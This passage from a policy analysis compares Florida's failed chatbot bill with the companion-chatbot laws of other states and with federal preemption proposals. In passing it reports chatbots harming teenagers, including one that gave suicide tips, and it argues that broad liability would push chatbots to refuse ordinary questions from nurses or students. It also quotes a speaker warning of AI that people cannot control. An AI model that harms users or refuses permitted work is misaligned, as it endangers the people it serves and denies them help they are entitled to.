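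| Target | Companion chatbot platforms, bot operators and AI technology companies | OpenAI and Altman | Companies that own, control or distribute an AI product |
| What the state must prove | A broken rule and, for the companion rules, knowledge or recklessness | Deceptive or unfair conduct, or a public nuisance | That the product participated in a crime; the company's required state of mind is unclear |
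| Consequences | Up to $50,000 per violation, and court orders | Damages and court orders | Fines, restitution, monitoring and suspension in Florida |

Most of the bill's requirements applied before anyone was hurt, and a company could check whether it had met them. Uthmeier's proposal would apply after a crime, and the outline does not specify which safeguards would be enough. Prosecutors would also have to prove their case beyond a reasonable doubt, a much higher standard than in a civil suit.

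The proposal does address violence and suicide, which the bill largely ignored. Florida already treats deliberately assisting a suicide as manslaughter, so a criminal law for AI companies could in principle cover a chatbot that coached someone through suicide. Such a law would be much harder to apply to the messages in Sewell Setzer's case, because "come home" is ambiguous and a court would have to decide what it means for software to do anything deliberately.

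OpenAI's response to the criminal investigation is also the most obvious objection to the proposed law. If a chatbot gives a criminal the same facts as a search engine or a library book, it seems unfair to punish only the chatbot's maker. MLex's *Tech companies should be liable for chatbot-assisted crimes, Florida AG says* (2026) quotes Uthmeier's answer that "AI is not a silent tool", because it "picks the hour, chooses the place" and guides the criminal through the plan. That is a good reply when a chatbot helps to plan a crime but a poor one when it answers an innocent-looking question, and a well-drafted law would need to separate the two.

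A broad version would probably also make chatbots less useful. A company that could be suspended from operating in Florida over one customer's crime would have a strong reason to refuse questions about medicines, locks or chemistry, even from nurses, locksmiths and students. CCIA had made a similar argument about the AI Bill of Rights, but it was weaker there because a platform that followed the bill's rules was safe from its penalties.

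### The new governor

Byron Donalds, the Republican whom Trump and a pro-AI super PAC supported, beat the Democrat David Jolly in November's election for governor. He takes office on January 5, 2027, according to *How Byron Donalds Could Change Florida Compared to Ron DeSantis* (Commander, 2026). Republicans also kept the attorney general's office, so the cases against OpenAI will probably continue.

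During his campaign for governor, Donalds rejected the main argument against the AI Bill of Rights. On June 1, the day Uthmeier sued OpenAI, he called AI policy a "slight disagreement" with Trump and said that "the states do need to lead" in setting rules. Latin Times' *Trump's Pick for Florida Governor Byron Donalds Breaks With Him on AI* (2026) reports that he thought Congress moved too slowly to be the only source of AI policy. Leek had made the same point in February, according to Local 10, telling a Senate committee, "If your plan is to wait for Congress, God help you."

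But a governor who wants state AI rules might not want the ones in the AI Bill of Rights, and Donalds has been more specific about data centers than about chatbots. In July he announced a bill in Congress that would require data centers to get their electricity and water from private sources (Brown 2026, *Florida GOP lawmaker and governor candidate says AI data center legislation keeps ...*). Jolly went further and promised a pause on new data centers (Saunders 2026, *David Jolly, Byron Donalds turn AI data centers into Florida campaign battleground*).

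After the election Donalds repeated a promise that "if a local community says no data center, then no data center". Auburndale, in central Florida, was already a test of that promise. Hundreds of people attended a city meeting there on November 16, most of them apparently opposed to a proposed center, according to Commander (2026), in *Byron Donalds may soon face first big test as Florida governor*. How Donalds handles Auburndale will show how far he is willing to go against a developer, but it will be little evidence of whether he would sign a parental consent rule.

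Donalds's relations with the legislature may matter as much as his views. Aubrey Jewett, a political scientist at the University of Central Florida, told Commander that DeSantis tended to tell legislators what to do, while Donalds seems more collaborative. This is a prediction, since Donalds has not yet governed, but he starts without DeSantis's long quarrel with the House.

### Garrison and Boyd

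The bigger change is in the House. Sam Garrison, a Republican from Fleming Island, succeeded Perez as speaker on November 17 and used his first speech to urge members to act on AI. He warned of systems that improve themselves so quickly that people can no longer understand or control them, and said many in the technology industry expect this within a year or two. "This is not science fiction," he said, according to The Miami Focal's *Florida Legislature Opens New Term With Affordability and AI Warnings* (2026). Rohrer and Goñi-Lessan (2026), in *Affordability, AI on agenda as legislature starts new term*, contrasted his urgency with the two years the House had spent deferring to Washington.

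The speech was not a complete surprise. In January Garrison had predicted that AI would probably be the session's biggest source of tension after property tax, according to Jax Today's *Rep. Garrison predicts AI debate as legislative session begins* (2026). The Miami Herald reported that Perez had suggested in April that his successor would take up the issue if Congress did not.

Garrison also created an Advanced Technology & Digital Security Committee to study AI and oversee the state's technology services. He had announced new committees in a memo on November 5, without naming their chairs or members, according to WUWF's *Incoming Florida House speaker recreates committee to eye public corruption* (2026). The technology committee is an obvious place to send an AI bill first. Rizo's bill had instead stalled in a subcommittee responsible for information technology budgets.

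However, the danger Garrison described is very different from the one that worried Leek. The AI Bill of Rights was about children's attachment to chatbots, and none of its rules would have slowed or supervised a system that improves itself. A law aimed at that risk would have to regulate the companies that develop the most advanced models, as Fiefia's bill in Utah tried to do. In early 2026, the White House fought this kind of state law harder than any other. Garrison could decide that chatbot rules are an easier place to start, but he did not commit to them in his speech.

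In the Senate, Jim Boyd, a Republican from Bradenton, replaced Albritton as president. He called it "imperative that we tackle affordability" but offered few details. *Affordability, artificial intelligence and more* (Soule, 2026) lists AI, education and the environment among the two leaders' other priorities for the next two years. As a senator, Boyd did not vote against the AI bill in March or April, so there is no obvious reason to expect him to block a new version.

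### Prospects for the 2027 session

By early December, no successor to Leek's SB 482 had drawn press attention, though a member may have filed one quietly. Uthmeier may yet find a sponsor for his proposed criminal penalties. Supporters of SB 482 must file a new bill even if they want the same rules.

They have time, though perhaps less than usual. Under the state constitution, regular sessions in odd-numbered years open on the first Tuesday after the first Monday in March, so the 2027 session begins on March 2 and, at the normal length of 60 days, ends on April 30. The Miami Focal reported that House leaders have proposed earlier deadlines for filing bills and a change that would let members rewrite and pass a bill on the same day. Same-day passage would help an AI bill if Garrison wanted to revise the Senate's text late in the session, but it would give companies and parents little chance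 to find mistakes like the ones in the data rule.

Property tax may leave legislators little time for other issues. In November voters approved Amendment 3, which exempts more of a home's value from tax and will cost local governments an estimated $12 billion. Garrison called it the state's biggest fiscal challenge in a generation, and legislators expect a special session on it. He is also due to preside over the 2028 session, according to The Capitolist's *Rep. Sam Garrison Designated as Next Florida House Speaker* (2025), so he could take up other issues then.

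The speaker still decides what the House considers, so one person could stop an AI bill in 2027, as Perez did in 2026. But Garrison, the new speaker, wants the House to act, and Donalds, the incoming governor, thinks states should lead on AI. The AI Bill of Rights will still lose its most determined supporter when DeSantis leaves office, and neither Garrison nor Donalds has shown the same attachment to it.

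Democrats could have more influence than they did in April. Their House caucus has grown to 50 members, its largest in decades, under Christine Hunschofsky. She sponsored her own bill on interactions with AI in 2026. Every Democratic senator who voted on SB 482 in March supported it, so Garrison could probably find votes in both parties for rules on children and chatbots.

If both chambers passed a bill, it could become law without Donalds's signature, but a veto would be hard to override. With 50 Democrats in a House of 120, Republicans have at most 70 seats, and an override would take 80 votes if every member voted.

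## State chatbot laws and federal preemption since April 2026

Eleven states had chatbot laws by June 2026, and Florida was not one of them. *Chatbot laws* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) lists California, Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, New York, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) gives the total as twelve but names the same eleven. Arizona's governor vetoed a similar bill.

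Georgia, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska are Republican-led. Nebraska enacted its law on April 14, two weeks before Perez turned away the Florida bill for the second time, saying Washington should go first. Republican states could evidently pass chatbot rules despite the president's order, although a large state whose governor openly disagreed with the White House on AI might have drawn more pressure than Nebraska did. In June, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) described states as increasingly doing what Trump had warned them against six months earlier.

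### California's SB 243

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) became law on October 13, 2025, ten weeks before Leek filed his bill, and took effect in January 2026. Leek seems to have worked from it. His December text defined AI and companion chatbots in nearly the same words, and the version the Florida Senate passed still had California's exclusions for customer service bots, video games and smart speakers.

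SB 243 applies to operators, meaning anyone who makes a companion chatbot platform available to users in California. An operator must:

- tell users that the chatbot is not human, if a reasonable person would otherwise think it was
- maintain a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a hotline or crisis text line
- publish the details of that protocol on its website
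- warn users that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors

If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also disclose that the user is talking to AI. It must remind the minor at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. It must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or directly telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct.

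California bars operators from letting a chatbot talk to anyone, including adults, unless they have a suicide protocol. Leek's bill closely parallels California's definitions, exclusions and reminder, so he probably had the California law as a model when he wrote it, but his bill has no comparable protocol.

From July 2027, operators must report each year how often they referred users to crisis services, and the state's Office of Suicide Prevention will publish the data. The reports will count referral notices, so one distressed user could account for many of them. Even so, legislators should get a better idea of how often these conversations happen from the reports than from a handful of lawsuits.

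SB 243 is weaker than the Florida bill on sexual content. Written sexual roleplay can fall outside SB 243 because it contains no images and may never directly tell the child to do anything. Florida's definition of harmful material included written descriptions.

In California, anyone injured by a violation can sue the operator for a court order, legal fees and the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation. A missed reminder that harmed nobody would not support a case. The plaintiff does not have to show that the operator was reckless, whereas Florida's bill would have required a minor to do so.

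SB 243 gave parents no role. It did not require their consent or offer them transcripts or alerts. It also did not require operators to check users' ages, so an operator that avoided learning them would have owed its users only the general protections.

### California's second law

California replaced the rules for minors within a year. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, "Adam's Law", on September 10, 2026. The law commemorates Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after receiving tips from ChatGPT (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). OpenAI supported the law.

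The enacted text, which GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces, first requires operators either to determine users' ages, mainly from information that an operating system or app store supplies, or to give all users the protections for children. Leek's bill had left companies to find their own method of determining age.

The 15-year-old who would have needed her mother's consent in Florida will be able to open an account by herself in California, if the operator accepts children. By default, the chatbot will not draw on her earlier conversations or send her push notifications, and she will be limited to one hour per session and two hours a day. Only a parent with a linked account can change these settings. A parent can also block access for a child under 16.

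This approach seems better than Florida's for a teenager whose parents would refuse consent or never respond. She keeps access to the chatbot, but without the memory that makes it feel like a friend. It is arguably worse for a parent who wants to decide in advance whether a child should use the product, because the operator does not have to ask the parent.

The law also lists fourteen kinds of behaviour that operators must take reasonable measures to prevent, including encouraging self-harm, simulating romantic interest in a child, claiming to be conscious, discouraging breaks and telling a child to hide the chatbot from parents. Others, such as "excessive praise or flattery", are hard to apply because an operator and a prosecutor could easily disagree about how much praise is excessive. These limits on a chatbot's words may also be harder to defend under the First Amendment than a time limit.

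Under the text, an operator that finds a credible and imminent threat of self-harm must either notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's or connect the child directly to a crisis line. Lecher writes that operators will have to alert parents, and does not mention the second option. The text also has two safeguards that the Florida bill lacked: the operator should not alert a parent if that would put the child at risk of serious harm, and it must tell the child when it alerts a parent.

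From January 1 to July 1, 2027, SB 243 and SB 1119 may require neither break reminders nor limits on sexual content for minors. SB 1119 deletes SB 243's special duties toward minors, including the three-hour reminder. The deletion has no delayed start date, so it should take effect on January 1, the usual date for new California laws, while most of the new duties start on July 1. The suicide protocol continues throughout.

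In California, public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. In the earlier example of an app with 200 children's accounts that break the rules, one negligent violation affecting all of them could cost $1 million, and an intentional one $3 million. Florida's maximum, counted the same way, was $10 million, but a platform that was merely careless would have owed nothing. California's wording also avoids much of the argument over what to count, although an app that broke several rules could still face several penalties per child.

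### Washington, Oregon and the Republican-led states

Washington's governor signed House Bill 2225 on March 24, according to the law firm Hunton (2026). The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) gives a reason similar to Leek's, stating that chatbots may "blur the distinction between human and artificial interaction" for minors and lead to emotional dependency. Washington went further than Leek's bill by restricting the techniques that create this dependency. IAPP, an association for privacy professionals, gives the examples of building a romantic bond with a minor and asking for gifts or purchases to keep the relationship going.

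Oregon enacted SB 1546 the same month. It requires operators to detect suicidal thoughts, interrupt the conversation with a crisis referral and make annual filings, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026). The Oregon and Washington laws both take effect on January 1 (Mayer Brown, *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws*, 2026). People can enforce Washington's law through the state's consumer protection act, according to the legal publisher Mondaq.

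| | Florida bill (not enacted) | California SB 1119 | Washington HB 2225 | Oregon SB 1546 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Minors, for the companion rules; users of almost any bot, for notices | Minors | All users, with more rules for minors | All users, with more rules for minors |
| Parental consent | Required to hold an account | Not required, but only a parent can relax the default limits | Not required | Not required |
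| Notice interval | Hourly | "Periodically" in long conversations | Hourly for minors, three hours for adults | Three hours for minors |
| Self-harm duties | Alert to a consenting parent | Crisis referral, plus a parental alert or helpline connection for imminent threats | Crisis protocol, which also covers eating disorders | Detection and crisis referral |
| Who may sue | Attorney general; minors | Public prosecutors; children who suffer actual harm, or their parents | Injured people, under the consumer protection act | Private plaintiffs |
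| Maximum penalty or damages | $50,000 per violation, plus up to $10,000 for the minor | $15,000 per child for each intentional violation, plus a child's actual damages | Actual damages, which a court may increase up to threefold, with a $25,000 cap | $1,000 per violation in statutory damages |
| In force | July 1, 2026, if enacted | July 1, 2027, for the main duties | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |

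Nebraska's Conversational AI Safety Act and Idaho's SB 1297, which closely follows it, both take effect on July 1, 2027. MultiState groups them with Oregon's law because their three-hour interval for reminders applies only to minors. Both conservative states also require crisis referrals, the kind of suicide rule that Florida's bill lacked.

Tennessee's SB 1580 prohibits AI systems from presenting themselves as licensed mental health professionals, Orrick reports. The prohibition is similar to DeSantis's rule on AI therapy, which Leek had left out of his bill.

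These laws also test Perez's complaint about fifty different state rules, and for reminders the problem looks small. A company that notified minors every hour and adults every three hours would satisfy every fixed interval that MultiState lists for the eleven states. Florida's general bot notice would have required hourly reminders for adults too, which the company could have met by changing one setting.

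Other differences are harder to manage. Morgan Lewis (2026), a law firm, warned companies not to assume that following California's first law, SB 243, would satisfy Washington or Oregon, partly because it lacked their stronger rules on manipulation. Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West* (2026) adds that the definitions may cover more products than operators expect, and that uncertainty could push companies to follow the strictest state's standard everywhere. If that happens, Florida's children might get some of California's protections without any Florida law, but they would have no way to enforce those protections, and a company could withdraw them at any time.

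### Where Florida was stricter and where it was weaker

Florida's bill gave parents much more control than any law in the table. It was the only one to require parental consent, and it let parents demand copies of every conversation. It also set the highest civil penalty, and its notice rule applied even to ordinary customer service bots.

Florida's bill was weaker on what a chatbot could do once a child had permission to use it. If a parent had consented, the platform could have let its character profess love for a 14-year-old and ask him to come back every night. Washington and California both restrict that. The difference is particularly relevant to Sewell Setzer's case, because a ban on simulated romance would apply to a chatbot's affectionate messages even when it was unclear whether they referred to suicide.

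Florida's bill would also have protected adults less than the laws of California, Washington and Oregon, which require crisis referrals for them. Under the bill, a suicidal 19-year-old would have been reminded every hour that a chatbot was not human, but the company would not have had to offer a hotline number.

Enforcement under Florida's bill would have been narrower than its severe terms suggested. The attorney general could have granted a cure period for most violations, and only minors could have sued under the companion rules. But a Florida minor could have sought up to $10,000, while an Oregon plaintiff gets $1,000 per violation, so a family suing over one serious violation might have preferred the Florida bill.

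The two approaches would work well together. Content rules would help protect children whose parents consent without understanding the product, and a consent requirement would let parents refuse if they think a 12-year-old should not have a chatbot friend. If Florida's legislators try again in 2027, adding a crisis protocol would be the easiest improvement. Both Democratic-led and Republican-led states have enacted rules that Florida could copy, and California's has been in force since January 2026.

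### Federal agencies and the courts

The administration focused on other kinds of AI law, mainly Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which dealt with "algorithmic discrimination", or AI output that may lead to decisions disfavoring some people. The Justice Department and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, both sued over that law. Colorado's governor signed a milder replacement on May 14, before any court had ruled, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The suits may have sped up the change, but the legislature had already amended the law, so they were probably not the only reason for it.

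In August the Justice Department backed xAI again, this time in the company's failed attempt to block Minnesota's "nudification" ban. According to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026), the department filed a statement of interest, which lets the government give its view in someone else's case.

This filing partly supports Perez's caution, because the department opposed Minnesota's ban even though the ban protects children, among others. But the ban is a different kind of law from a parental consent rule, and none of the federal challenges that drew attention in 2026 targeted a companion chatbot law.

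Broadband Breakfast's account of the year's main preemption efforts does not mention the Commerce Department's list of "onerous" state laws, which was due in March under Trump's order. If the department published the list, it seems to have had little effect by late November. *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026) describes a second Justice Department task force, whose job is to coordinate criminal and civil enforcement involving AI. It is separate from the one that Trump told to challenge state laws.

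On July 1, the Federal Trade Commission voted 2–0 to seek comments on a draft policy statement about AI accuracy. The draft treats a law like Colorado's as "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme, meaning that the state law gives way even though Congress never expressly said it should. By then, Colorado had repealed the rules in question (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*).

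The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law. EPIC's argument is strong with respect to the policy statement itself, because such a statement only describes how an agency reads the law. But a court could still agree with the agency's reading of a federal statute. In late November, Broadband Breakfast was still asking whether the commission's theory or the Justice Department's task force would produce a court ruling before Congress acted.

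### The bills in Congress

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft AI bill on June 4. It would have barred states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. In return, large developers would have had to address and disclose catastrophic risks. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought this did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

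Their later bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), would restrict states more narrowly. It would bar them from imposing new substantive duties on AI developers for risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. It expressly preserves state protections for minors, generally applicable laws, rules for those who deploy or use AI, and a state's own purchasing.

In June the White House was negotiating a broader deal to block state AI laws in exchange for the Kids Online Safety Act, the NO FAKES Act and federal age verification, according to *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* (Stan, 2026). The Kids Online Safety Act concerns how online platforms treat children, and the NO FAKES Act concerns AI copies of people's voices and likenesses. Free speech groups objected. The offer suggests that the White House recognised Congress would be unlikely to remove state protections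 for children without replacing them.

By September, senators were drafting a third approach, which would create a duty of care for AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, but would also override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). That month, a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general urged Congress to regulate AI development immediately (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026, *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans*). Their appeal does not settle the argument over preemption, because someone can want a federal law and still want to keep state ones.

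Democrats won both houses of Congress in November's midterm elections and take control in January 2027, which has changed the bargaining over preemption. Trahan is already asking for more. On November 19 she called for "floor preemption", under which federal law would set a minimum and states could keep stricter rules. The White House had asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard", which is closer to a maximum.

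Democrats cannot impose a floor by themselves. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) stresses that any bill must survive a presidential veto and hopes this will produce a light-touch compromise. It could just as easily produce no law at all, which would leave state laws in force unless courts struck them down. A deadlock therefore favours the states that have already acted.

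### What would happen to the Florida bill

Suppose Florida enacted the March 2026 text unchanged in 2027, and Congress then passed one of these proposals.

The FRONTIER Act would displace almost none of the Florida bill. The consent rule, parental controls and reminders protect minors. The ban on certain foreign AI suppliers concerns state purchasing, and the school rules mostly govern how schools and children use AI. Florida's likeness law applies to advertisers whether or not they use AI, and the bill's addition to that law would regulate people who use AI images, not developers.

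The bot notices and the data rule are less certain because no exception specifically covers them. A notice that a bot is not human is a kind of transparency, but it doesn't disclose a risk. Most companies that would have to show one are also deploying a bot that someone else developed. OpenAI both develops and deploys ChatGPT, so it could argue that a duty on the deployer is really a duty on the developer. That argument would probably fail, because accepting it would leave the exception for deployers with little effect on the largest chatbots.

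The data rule restricts sales and disclosures of personal information, which are outside the three areas. It mentions audits only as evidence that a company may offer in its defence. California's SB 1119 would be a harder case, because it requires independent audits of companion chatbots. Its supporters would have to rely on the exception for minors.

Trahan's floor would be at least as favorable to the Florida bill, but if Congress extended it to chatbots for children, judges would have to decide which state rules were "more protective". That would be difficult for a parent's right to read a child's conversations, which may protect a 12-year-old from a predatory chatbot but expose a 17-year-old to a hostile parent. A company could argue that a federal rule that gave parents fewer powers protected teenagers better.

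If the White House's deal followed the March framework, it would be most likely to override the bot notices and the data rule, since the framework has no clear exception for either. The contract ban and the rules for public schools would probably survive. The NO FAKES Act could replace much of the likeness section, depending on how Congress worded its preemption clause. It might also protect Floridians' voices, which Leek's bill never mentioned.

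The companion rules would stand if Congress exempted all state laws on child safety, as Trump's order recommended. If Congress used the March framework's narrower exception for "generally applicable" laws, the consent, transcript and reminder requirements might all be preempted. Federal age verification would not give parents a say before an account was opened.

The Senate draft could displace the most state law. If its override reached every state law that singles out AI, Florida would lose the companion rules, notices, data rule and school limits. It might also lose the contract ban. The older likeness law should survive because it does not depend on AI. Families would instead have the new federal duty of care, whose value to them would depend on whether they could sue over a breach. Negotiators might well add an exception for children, as the House sponsors did.

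The FTC's policy statement would hardly affect the bill, even if a court accepted its reasoning, because the statement concerns state laws that make AI less accurate. A notice that a chatbot is not human is accurate.

The FRONTIER Act would matter more for the danger that Garrison described in November. A Florida law that made developers of self-improving AI disclose risks, submit to audits and report incidents would fall within the three areas that the bill bars states from regulating. Under Trahan's revision, Florida could still pass such a law if it was stricter than the federal one.
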